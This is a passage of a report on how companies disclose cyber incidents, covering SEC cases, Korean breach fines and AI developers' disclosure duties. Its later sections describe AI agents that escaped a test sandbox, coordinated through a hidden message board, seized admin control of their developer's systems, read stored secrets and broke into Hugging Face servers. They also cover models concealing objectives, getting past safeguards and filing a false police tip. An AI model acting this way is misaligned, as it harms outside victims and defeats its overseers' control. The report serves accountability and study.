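A company can lawfully keep most of its bad news to itself, as the *Macquarie* ruling confirmed, but what it does say must not mislead investors on a material point. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude. The same incident can be material at a small company and immaterial at a large one, since a 10 percent chance of losing $500 million matters a great deal to a company that earns $200 million a year and very little to one that earns $50 billion. The SEC also expects companies to consider damage to their reputation and the likelihood of lawsuits or investigations.

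Many disputes concern "risk factors", the warnings that public companies include in their filings. A warning that hackers might steal data can mislead investors if hackers have already stolen it. In March 2018 Google found that a software bug had exposed private profile data on its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue over those reports, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

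### Yahoo's silence

Within days of an intrusion in December 2014, Yahoo's security team learned that Russian hackers had taken what the team called the company's "crown jewels", including usernames, email addresses and phone numbers, according to the SEC's *Altaba, Formerly Known as Yahoo!, Charged* (2018). The breach affected more than 500 million accounts (Addleman and Newman, *SEC Brings First Enforcement Action Against a Public Company*, 2018). Senior managers and the legal department learned of the breach, but Yahoo did not tell its auditors or outside lawyers.

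For almost two years, Yahoo's filings mentioned only the risk of a breach. In July 2016 Yahoo agreed to sell its main business to the telecoms company Verizon. In the sale agreement, which it also filed with the SEC, Yahoo denied knowing of any significant breach. It announced the theft on 22 September 2016.

In April 2018, Altaba, the holding company left over from the sale, agreed to pay $35 million to settle with the SEC, without admitting or denying the allegations. It was the first time the SEC had charged a public company over inadequate disclosure of a cyber breach, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Yahoo’s Successor Settles First-Ever Case Involving SEC Charges* (2018). The SEC relied on provisions that a company can violate through carelessness, and it later did the same with Blackbaud.

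An investigation ordered by Yahoo's board found that the company's lawyers had enough information in 2014 to justify further inquiry but did not pursue it. It did not find that anyone had intentionally suppressed the facts. Cruise had also commissioned the inquiry that cleared its staff of deceit.

The consequences for Yahoo's executives were mild. The general counsel, Ronald Bell, resigned without severance pay. The chief executive, Marissa Mayer, lost her cash bonus for 2016 and gave up her share award for 2017, but still qualified for a severance package of about $23 million when the sale closed. Neither faced charges, unlike Uber's security chief.

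### The price cut and the fine

In February 2017 Verizon and Yahoo cut the sale price by $350 million, to $4.48 billion. The cut was ten times the SEC's later penalty. Yahoo also agreed to share some of the future legal costs of its breaches and to keep all liability for shareholder lawsuits and the SEC's investigation. One shareholder suit had cost Yahoo $80 million by the time of the SEC settlement, according to Davis Polk's *SEC Shows Late Cyberbreach Disclosure Can Result in Enforcement*.

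Most of the $350 million price cut reflected the breaches themselves rather than Yahoo's delay in disclosing them. Verizon was buying a business that had lost its users' data, and would probably have paid less for it even if Yahoo had disclosed the theft in 2014. The cut also reflected a second, larger breach from 2013, which Yahoo announced in December 2016.

The $35 million penalty was large by 2018 standards but too small to make disclosure cheaper than concealment. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that disclosing the breach cost Yahoo the whole $350 million and concealing it added only the penalty. Concealment would then have been cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery was above 91 percent. Adding the $80 million settlement lowers that threshold to 75 percent. If the breach had come to light only after the sale, Yahoo's shareholders might have kept the full price, though Verizon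 could have sued.

Yahoo's later conduct provides little evidence about specific deterrence, because the company sold its operating business before the SEC penalised it. The biggest correction came from the new owner, Verizon, which announced in October 2017 that the 2013 breach had affected all three billion Yahoo accounts, three times the earlier figure. Like Uber's new chief executive, Verizon had played no part in the original failure to disclose.

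### Boeing's statements after two crashes

The Boeing case concerned statements to the public. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both planes had MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. In each crash, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

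According to the SEC (2022), Boeing and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, knew after the first crash that MCAS posed an ongoing safety issue. The SEC objected to two sets of statements:

- In November 2018, Boeing issued a press release that Muilenburg had edited and approved. It picked out facts from the Indonesian investigators' report that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance. It also called the 737 MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", without mentioning that Boeing had found a safety problem with MCAS and was already redesigning it.
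- In April 2019, six weeks after the second crash, Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that there had been no "surprise or gap" in the plane's certification. By then Boeing had found documents suggesting that it had not told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, key facts about MCAS.

The investigators had raised questions about the maintenance and the crew, but a reader who learned only about those questions would have concluded that the plane itself was sound.

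Boeing paid $200 million, about one day of its 2022 revenue, and Muilenburg paid $1 million. The board had ousted Muilenburg in December 2019, and he left with pension benefits and shares worth about $62 million. Boeing and Muilenburg both settled without admitting or denying that they had acted negligently, according to American Machinist's *SEC Fines Boeing, Ex-CEO Over 737 MAX Statements* (2022).

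In a separate criminal case, prosecutors accused Boeing of conspiring before the crashes to defraud the FAA about MCAS. They deferred the prosecution in January 2021 under a $2.5 billion deal, most of it compensation for airlines. In 2024 they said Boeing had broken the deal, and Boeing negotiated a guilty plea, which a judge rejected. He dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request, after Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement worth $1.1 billion.

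The SEC's case covered statements that aviation rules did not. Investors read press releases and newspapers, so a listed company that gives reporters a false account of an accident may also mislead its shareholders. The SEC can act only if the account is material to shareholders, which was easy to show after two crashes of Boeing's most important product.

### The four-day rule

Yahoo could stay silent for so long partly because no SEC rule specifically required it to announce a breach. The four-day rule of July 2023 introduced such a requirement. A company judges for itself whether a cyber incident is material, but must do so "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the company. It can omit technical details that would hinder the response. The US Attorney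 General can authorise a delay if publication would endanger national security or public safety.

The rule has also given extortionists a new threat, which is to report their victims for not disclosing an attack. In November 2023, a month before the rule took effect, the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it claimed to have hacked, had not reported the attack.

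Few companies have used the new filing. Paul Hastings, a law firm, counted 75 filings from 48 companies during most of the rule's first year, including voluntary filings under other items and updates on the same incident. Companies made 78 percent of disclosures within eight days of discovering the incident, but fewer than one in ten filings described its material impact, which investors most need to know.

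Such thin filings can be innocent, because four days after deciding that an attack is serious, a company may still not know what the attackers took. Some early filers had not decided that the incident was material. In January 2024, for example, Microsoft reported that Russian state hackers had read some of its senior leaders' emails, but said that the intrusion had not materially affected its operations. Such filings prompted the SEC official to advise companies in May 2024 to use the new item only for material incidents.

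Paul Hastings also found that incident disclosures had risen 60 percent since the rule took effect. This suggests the rule led companies to disclose incidents they would previously have kept quiet, though the rise could also reflect more attacks or more reports of minor incidents. The evidence that the rule made companies disclose incidents sooner is stronger than the evidence that it made their disclosures useful.

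### SolarWinds and its customers

In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. As many as 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers broke into some of their networks. In October 2024 the SEC penalised four companies that had played down the intrusions into their networks.

| Company | What the SEC said was misleading | Penalty |
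|---|---|---|
| Unisys | It called cyber risks hypothetical, though it knew of two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | It said hackers had reached a "limited number" of emails, but they had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | It described cyber intrusions and their risks only in generic terms | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | It left out what kind of code the hackers had taken and how many encrypted credentials they had reached | $990,000 |

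The four penalties total just under $7 million, a fifth of what Altaba paid. All four companies made their statements before the four-day rule existed, so the SEC relied on older provisions. Avaya and Mimecast had disclosed an attack and were penalized for understating it. A company that said nothing might have been safer, at least until an outsider revealed the attack. Two of the SEC's five commissioners dissented, accusing the agency of judging the companies with hindsight.

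The SEC had less success against SolarWinds itself. In October 2023 it sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, including the claims about what SolarWinds told investors after discovering the attack. He thought the agency was relying on hindsight, since the company had made its first announcement within days, while it was still investigating. He kept the claims about a statement praising the company's security practices, which had been on its website before the attack. The SEC dropped those claims in November 2025 and cannot bring them again.

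The ruling protects companies that report early with incomplete information, which is probably good for disclosure. The SEC dropped the rest of the case after a change of leadership, and companies may reasonably take that as a sign that the agency has become less interested in such cases. Shareholders can still sue, and SolarWinds had already settled with its shareholders for $26 million.

In May 2025 five banking trade groups petitioned the SEC to repeal the four-day rule, arguing that early publicity can help attackers and confuse investors. The rule was still in force in January 2026, when the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, began a wider review of what companies must disclose in their filings. Repeal would remove the deadline but leave the ban on misleading statements.

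### Which AI developers are covered

Some frontier labs belong to companies that have been public for years, including Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. SpaceX, which bought the lab xAI in February 2026, listed its shares that June. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, submitted a confidential draft registration statement the same month. Anthropic (2026) announced the public version on 26 October. Its shares began trading in November after it raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

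OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has also taken the first step toward an IPO. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that the company said on 8 June 2026 it had filed a confidential draft with the SEC. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026) adds that OpenAI announced the filing because it expected the news to leak.

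The four-day rule doesn't apply to private companies, but the ban on fraud covers private share sales too. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with misleading its investors about its technology. OpenAI has raised billions from private investors, so it could face a similar claim if it misled them about a material incident. Unlike with public companies, outsiders rarely see what a private company tells its investors.

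### What Anthropic told investors about incidents

The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Length is a poor measure of candour because warnings also protect the company. An investor who bought shares after reading about a danger will struggle to claim that the company hid it.

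Some of the warnings concern misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's instructions or intentions. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage warning that misaligned behaviour by the models Anthropic uses to write code and do research could introduce vulnerabilities or lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls". The company also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. This is a more serious admission than the usual warning about hackers because it concerns the company's ability to find incidents.

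Anthropic's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). By acknowledging that some circumventions have already happened, Anthropic avoids the mistake that Yahoo and Unisys made when they presented past failures as hypothetical. But the sentence does not identify the safeguards or explain what happened when they failed, so it does more to protect Anthropic from a lawsuit than to inform readers about any incident.

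Anthropic has described some incidents elsewhere, announcing, for instance, that its models had hacked three organisations on their own during tests. Such announcements become part of the "total mix" of information available to investors, who would find it hard to argue that a prospectus misled them about events the company had already made public. It would be harder for the company to defend a prospectus that spoke only of what "could" happen when an incident had already occurred and nobody outside the company knew about it.

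Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing plays down the danger. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Reporters at Fortune and Axios thought the warnings were among the wildest that any company had given investors. Both views can be right, because even a brief mention of human extinction is unusual in a prospectus.

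The filing process produced at least one prompt update. On 2 November Anthropic amended its filing to say that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research progress, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Eight days later, it amended the filing again to say that it had met the threshold, based mainly on what it expected from future models. The updates concerned a research forecast rather than an incident, but they show that a company selling shares has to keep its disclosures up to date.

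The potential liability is much larger than anything Yahoo faced. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares in an offering can recover losses caused by a material falsehood or omission in the registration statement, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Buyers could claim nothing if the price didn't fall, but if an omitted incident later pushed Anthropic's shares 10 percent below their offer price, they could in theory claim about $8 billion.

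### Incidents that investors may never hear about

Now that Anthropic is listed, the four-day rule also applies to it. The rule defines a cyber incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information on them. A model that leaked customers' data or disabled security controls on its developer's servers could fit that definition. A model that broke into another organisation's network would fit less well, because the definition covers threats to the company's own systems and data. Harmful advice to a user would not fit.

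Materiality is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's revenue was almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a $100 million incident would equal 0.6 percent of one quarter's revenue. The share would be smaller at Alphabet or Meta. Philadelphia police say an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation, ABC News reports. That could be very serious for a suspect, but its direct cost to Anthropic is probably trivial.

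An incident that frightens customers could still be material, especially at a company that sells itself on safety. Before the public filing, Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* warned that failures by autonomous AI agents could bring legal liability, tighter regulation or a loss of business customers' trust, and advised investors to look for disclosures about material safety incidents. But the company is the first to judge what is material, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that a near miss is not. A model's failed attempt to escape its controls may have cost nothing, even if regulators and researchers would learn more from it than from an expensive data breach.

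Shareholders who want fuller reporting also have little power to demand it. Anthropic's founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors who dislike the company's disclosures can sell their shares or sue. The public cannot see what OpenAI proposes to tell investors about incidents until the company files a public version of its draft.

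## KT, SK Telecom and Coupang: South Korea's move to larger penalties

South Korea raised the penalties for every company after three large data breaches came to light in 2025, at the mobile carriers SK Telecom and KT and the online retailer Coupang. American authorities, by contrast, mostly dealt with companies like Cruise and Uber one at a time. The three South Korean companies had all disclosed their breaches late, and KT and Coupang had also deleted logs that investigators needed.

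After a hack, Korean companies have 24 hours to report the security incident to the Ministry of Science and ICT. If personal data leaked, they have 72 hours to report the leak to the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the privacy regulator, and to tell the people affected.

### SK Telecom: a record fine and a small one for delay

SK Telecom reported its breach in April 2025. Hackers had taken SIM card data for all 23 million of its users, and the company offered them free replacement cards. The PIPC found that the company had neglected encryption, antivirus software and security updates, according to Asia Business Daily's *Plenary Session Held on the 27th to Announce Investigation Results*. That August the regulator fined the company 134.791 billion won ($97 million), then the largest privacy fine in Korean history.

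SK Telecom also paid a separate penalty of 9.6 million won, about $7,000, for notifying its customers late. The main fine was 14,000 times larger. If a company that disclosed a breach had to pay the main fine, and a company caught hiding one had to pay both, hiding it would be cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery was above 99.99 percent.

In early 2026 SK Telecom sued to overturn the fine, according to a news report that USTR, the US trade office, holds as an exhibit.

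### KT: malware it found and did not report

KT's breach was discovered because customers complained about payments they had not made. Criminals had copied the credentials of KT's femtocells, small base stations that improve the signal indoors, and used fake femtocells to intercept payment codes. They had access to the network for almost a year, until September 2025, and took about 240 million won from 368 people. KT first reported 5,560 victims, then filed two further reports. The final count was 16,647, according to PIPC (2026).

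Investigators then found an older incident. In March 2024 KT had discovered malware on its servers, including BPFDoor, which gives hackers a hidden way past a firewall. KT asked the security firm Trend Micro for an antivirus update, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *KT again in hot water with gov't*. Trend Micro later warned publicly that hackers had targeted a Korean telecoms company, but did not name KT because it was a client. KT dealt with the infections by July 2024 without checking whether anyone had stolen data, and told neither authority.

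After forensic analysis, a joint team of officials and private experts announced in November 2025 that KT had known of 43 infected servers, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Knew of 43 Malware-Infected Servers but Failed to Report*. The PIPC's later release puts the joint team's count at 41, including 38 on systems that handled personal data. By the end of its work, the team had found 103 types of malware on 94 KT servers, compared with 33 types at SK Telecom, according to Daum's *Gov't urges KT to waive contract termination fees over hacking incident*.

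KT also obstructed the investigation, according to the PIPC. In April 2025, while the authorities were investigating a breach at another carrier, evidently SK Telecom, KT's servers were also being checked for malware, and KT deleted the logs of ten of them. It later told the PIPC that it had no data about the infected servers. After forensic work exposed the deletion, KT changed its account and, after the deadline, handed over some logs it had kept separately. The scrutiny that followed SK Telecom's report therefore seems to have led KT to hide more. SK Telecom had not yet been fined, so KT was probably reacting to the risk of exposure rather than the size of any penalty.

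Because the logs had been deleted, the PIPC could not establish what had happened on the 38 servers. On 29 July 2026 it fined KT 53.979 billion won (about $38 million). The fine was the PIPC's third-largest, according to Money Today's *Personal Information Protection Commission imposes 54 billion won fine on KT* (2026), but it was based on KT's poor control of its femtocells. KT faces a criminal complaint of obstruction for its handling of the malware.

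A third carrier, LG Uplus, had reinstalled the operating systems on some affected servers and scrapped others before the PIPC began to investigate. The PIPC referred it for criminal investigation as well. But the commission acknowledges a loophole in Korean privacy law, which punishes tampering with evidence only during an investigation. A company that destroys its records before then may escape punishment.

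### Coupang: thousands of accounts or tens of millions

Coupang learned of its breach on 17 November 2025, about five months after it began. A former employee had stolen a signing key, which let him forge the tokens that keep customers logged in. Coupang reported the breach to the PIPC on 20 November, according to Digital Today (2026). Estimates of its scale then changed several times.

| When | Figure | What it counted |
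|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About 4,500 | Customers affected, by Coupang's first count |
| November 2025 | 33.7 million | Accounts affected, by Coupang's revised count |
| February 2026 | About 3,000 | Accounts whose data the attacker kept, according to Coupang |
| February 2026 | 33.67 million | Accounts leaked, according to the ministry's team |
| June 2026 | 37.5 million | People affected, including non-members, according to the PIPC |

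The first number was wrong, and Coupang corrected it within weeks. The 3,000 is harder to judge because it is Coupang's count of the accounts whose data the former employee kept, rather than those he accessed. In its *Response to the JIT Report regarding the November 2025 data incident* (2026), Coupang accepts that he accessed more than 33 million accounts but says he kept data from only about 3,000 and later deleted it. The company says this matches his sworn confession and the devices he used, all of which have been recovered, and that nobody has misused the data.

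The ministry treated the 3,000 figure as the company's claim and based its own count on Coupang's servers. *Korean gov't confirms 33.67 mil. user records leaked in Coupang breach* (Nam, 2026) quotes the ministry's cybersecurity chief, Choi Woo-hyuk, as saying that "calling it an access does not mean less liability". The attacker had a system that could send data to cloud servers abroad, but the team could not tell whether he had used it, and the recovered devices can't show that either.

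Coupang had a stronger case when it objected to some of the government's larger numbers. The team reported 148 million views of a page listing delivery addresses, but a program that loads the same pages repeatedly can produce many more views than victims. Coupang also said that 50,000 queries about entrance codes for apartment buildings had reached only 2,609 accounts with such codes. But each account can hold up to 20 delivery addresses, many presumably belonging to friends and relatives, so counting accounts may understate the number of people exposed.

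Both of Coupang's main figures could therefore be true, but the smaller one was a poor guide for customers, who needed to know that a stranger had been able to copy their address. Coupang also gave the SEC the 3,000 figure, according to Daum's *Coupang faces record-high fine of $409 million over last year's data breach* (2026), and the PIPC's count is more than 10,000 times higher.

The dispute extended to how Coupang had reached its findings. Coupang said it had cooperated with South Korea's intelligence service in its inquiry. The service called this "blatant falsehoods" and requested a perjury complaint (Choi, 2025, *National Assembly Files Charges Against 7 Individuals Including Coupang's Kim Beom-seok*). Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon later said that Coupang's Korean subsidiary had agreed to the government's findings before their release, and that the rebuttal came from the American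 headquarters (Financial News, 2026, *Bae Kyung-hoon*).

Coupang's other failures are easier to establish. The ministry said Coupang had reported the breach late. On 21 November the government ordered the company to preserve evidence, and six days later Coupang manually deleted five months of access logs, destroying the record of 13 percent of the hacker's activity. It ignored four government requests to notify customers. It discovered another 160,000 victims on 30 January 2026 and took six days to tell them.

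In June 2026 the PIPC fined Coupang 423.6 billion won for the breach and 201.1 billion won for tracking users on other websites without their consent. News stories often give the total, about $409 million, as the fine for the breach. Coupang's lack of cooperation made the breach fine heavier, according to SBS Star's *PIPC Imposes Record Fine of Up to 625 Billion Won on Coupang*. Coupang is suing to overturn both fines. On 5 November a court refused to suspend the breach fine in the meantime, reasoning that the company could recover from the loss (Yoon, 2026, *Court rejects Coupang's request to suspend execution of breach-related penalty*). A different panel suspended the tracking fine the next day.

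### Customers, vouchers and share prices

Coupang's largest known cost was its compensation plan. It offered each of more than 33 million customers vouchers worth 50,000 won ($34), with a total face value of 1.685 trillion won, according to *Coupang hit with record $409M data breach fine in Korea*. That is four times the fine for the breach, though vouchers cost a retailer less than their face value because some customers never use them and others spend extra. The company warned that revenue growth would slow as a result, and by June its shares had fallen about 35 percent since the start of the year, according to Fortune (2026).

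The head of Coupang's Korean business, Park Dae-jun, resigned in December 2025. *Coupang ordered to pay data leak victims $70 each* (Jung, 2026) reports that a state-run mediation committee told the company in July 2026 to pay 100,000 won each to 50 customers. The total is trivial for Coupang, but paying the same amount to the holders of all 33.7 million accounts would cost about 3.4 trillion won, eight times the fine.

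Losing customers can be a heavier penalty for a mobile carrier than a fine. TelecomTV's *SK Telecom fined, slammed by regulator over data breach* described SK Telecom's fine as tiny compared with its costs, lost revenue and damaged reputation. Customers on fixed contracts usually have to pay to leave early, which helps a carrier keep them after a scandal. In December 2025 the government concluded that KT's security lapses obliged it to waive these fees, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Liable for Penalty Fee Waiver Due to Security Lapses*.

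Customers can leave a company over a breach only if they know about it. Someone who left SK Telecom in the spring of 2025 might well have moved to KT, which was hiding infections of its own. By staying silent, KT may therefore have won customers from a competitor that had reported its breach. Customers also leave because of the breach itself, so a company that fears losing them has a reason to stay silent.

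### Fines tied to revenue

The amended privacy law took effect on 11 September 2026. It raises the maximum fine from 3 to 10 percent of a company's total revenue, according to 박 (2026), in *과징금 세지고 CEO 책임 커진다…11일 개인정보보호법 새 체계 가동*. European law also ties some fines to revenue. The higher Korean maximum applies in three situations:

- A company violates the law repeatedly within three years, deliberately or through gross negligence.
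- A violation of that kind harms at least 10 million people.
- A leak happens because the company did not obey an order to correct a problem.

The law is not retroactive, so it does not cover the 2025 breaches. Coupang's average revenue was about 36 trillion won a year, so its maximum fine under the new law would be roughly 3.6 trillion won. The PIPC fined it about 1.2 percent of that revenue for the breach, less than half of what the old law allowed. Raising the maximum makes little difference if the regulator sets fines well below it. KT's femtocell leak would not have met the new law's 10 million threshold.

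Companies must now also warn people when a leak is possible, without waiting to confirm it. According to BigGo ファイナンス's *韓国、個人情報流出を繰り返せば売上高の10%を課徴金に…11日から強化版保護法を施行* (2026), the PIPC can increase a fine by up to 30 percent if the company failed to report or notify, and reduce it by up to 40 percent for earlier investment in security or a quick response. A 30 percent increase would have added about 40 billion won to SK Telecom's fine, compared with the 9.6 million won it paid for late notice.

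In the best case for disclosure under these adjustments, a company that responds quickly pays 60 percent of the basic fine, and one that is caught hiding a leak pays 130 percent. Considering only the fine, disclosure is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above 46 percent, down from 99.99 percent. This comparison still leaves out the loss of customers and the lawsuits that a company may avoid by keeping quiet.

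### Investigations without a company's report

The second law, the Network Act, covers hacking more broadly. Under the old version, the government could begin an investigation only after the affected company reported an incident, according to BKL's *Amendment to the IT Network Act* (2026). The PIPC had more freedom, and opened its KT inquiry after press reports of fraudulent payments.

Since 1 October 2026 the ministry has been able to investigate on suspicion alone, according to 화우's *기타정책동향* (2026). A new committee considers whether an investigation is needed. The new power is probably the most useful of the changes, because it raises the chance of discovery without giving companies more reason to avoid reporting. A public warning like Trend Micro's, which named no company, might now give the ministry grounds to question each carrier.

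The same law allows fines of up to 3 percent of revenue for a company that has two or more incidents within five years through intent or gross negligence. The rule may improve security, but it also gives a company that has reported one hack a reason to hide the next.

The loophole for destroying evidence before an investigation remains open. The PIPC wants criminal penalties and fines for such destruction, the power to order companies to preserve evidence, and rewards for whistleblowers. The proposed 2027 budget includes 9.4 billion won for the rewards. An employee who knows that logs were deleted could expose a concealment that outside investigators would not find.

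### Are companies reporting sooner?

Companies and public bodies are reporting more leaks. The PIPC received 167 reports in 2022 and 447 in 2025 (최, 2026, *개인정보위, 대형 유출 '중요사건'으로 묶는다⋯12·6·3개월 처리체계 도입*). It received 1,019 in the first ten months of 2026 (유, 2026, *올해 개인정보 유출신고, 작년 건수 2배 넘어*). The pace doubled during 2026, from 72 reports a month through June to about 147 a month from July to October.

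That timing fits the theory that Coupang's fine in June and the new law in September made companies more candid. It fits equally well with the regulator's explanation that AI has made hacking faster and cheaper. The figures also leave out the time between discovery and report, so they don't show whether companies are reporting sooner.

At least one company still reported a leak late after the record fine against SK Telecom. A leak at the streaming service TVING emerged in June 2026, and the ministry said in September that it would fine the company for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 "티빙 지연신고 과태료 계획"…IITP 해킹엔 "매우 송구*. One case isn't enough to conclude that the larger fines failed, and TVING's leak came before either new law took effect.

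The PIPC has only 31 investigators, and the cases it decided in the first half of 2026 took an average of 369 days. At that pace, it would not decide the first case under the 10 percent rule until about September 2027.

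## OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion: an account given in stages

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said its own models had done it, and it released further details in stages, ending with a technical report on 26 August. State law did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, so the company largely decided for itself what to tell the public and when.

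### What the models did

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards that its public products use so that it could measure the limits of the models' abilities. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

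OpenAI ran the models as separate agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. Some of the problems were probably impossible, and agents that got stuck on them began leaving messages for one another on an internal software service. They also found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

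Some OpenAI employees had seen parts of this behaviour weeks earlier. The table draws on the technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the statement that OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July and later updated, and a talk by two OpenAI employees at the Black Hat security conference.

| Date | Who knew or said what | What the public still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | Any word of this |
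| 27 June | OpenAI staff traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym run and let the run continue | Any word of this |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the software service. It made fixes, told the software's maker and resumed testing | Any word of this |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an autonomous AI agent | Whose agent it was |
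| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face | The link |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The dates, the number of agents, the earlier warning signs and the other services affected |
| 28 July | OpenAI said the agents had also used accounts on four other services | The names of those services, and the warning signs |
| 29 July | OpenAI named its outside reviewers | Their terms and findings |
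| 5 August | OpenAI employees described activity going back to May and a breach of the company's own systems | A full written account of what staff had noticed |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and outside researchers published theirs | The agents' exact instructions and the full logs |

Only some parts of the company knew about the warning signs. One team saw the message board in May, and the staff who handled the June alert saw it too. But according to the technical report, the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. Blackbaud's managers had been similarly uninformed.

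In the technical report, OpenAI conceded that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It used the blunter "should have" in a blog post the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### What each statement added

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI identified the culprit, which Hugging Face had been unable to do. OpenAI also named the test and admitted that the models had been running with reduced safeguards. But the statement described a single escape from a "highly isolated environment" and didn't mention that agents had taken over part of that environment two weeks earlier.

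The statement also said OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity "internally". This was true of an alert on 19 July, but a reader could easily have assumed OpenAI had noticed the attack while it was happening. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) corrected that impression. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked what they were. The technical report later confirmed the main dates in the story.

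Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement the next day. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, pointed out that OpenAI had now named the software its agents exploited to get online, which Hugging Face had not done. OpenAI did not name the four other services. The technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud company, identified one of them by confirming that the agents had hacked a Modal customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Modal's own platform was not compromised.

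Two of the bullet points were narrower than they looked. OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in the attack on Hugging Face. This mattered commercially because OpenAI was seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model. The statement appears to be accurate, but the technical report later revealed that a research model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, had regained administrator access to one of the company's own systems on 19 July.

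OpenAI also said it had not found any other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Yet agents had taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters nine days earlier. The company may have meant only harm to outsiders, but it did not say so.

The Black Hat talk on 5 August supplied the largest missing part of the account. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the talk revealed that agents had caused the outage in early July, and that OpenAI had investigated and thought it had fixed the problem. This made the intrusion look less like an isolated accident and more like the latest in a series of escapes.

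The technical report added the May sighting, the June alert and the decision to let the test continue. It also disclosed that the agents had been able to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026) and that training may have rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack.

### An ordinary investigation

Much of this sequence is what one would expect from a company still finding out what had happened. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI told the public the next day, while Uber took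 a year to disclose its breach.

OpenAI called its first findings preliminary and promised more. It could not have given a full account on 21 July because investigators had to reconstruct the work of hundreds of agents. It also volunteered facts that outsiders might never have discovered, including the breach of its own systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, OpenAI had described another incident a day before the Hugging Face statement, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub.

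Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was also supportive. He thanked OpenAI for its help and wrote that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent on their part", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The victim's praise deserves some weight, but it was for the joint investigation, and OpenAI printed some of it in its own statement. Fortune (2026) reported that Delangue had also asked OpenAI to publish redacted records of what the agents did, so he evidently wanted the public to know more.

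### What OpenAI could have said sooner

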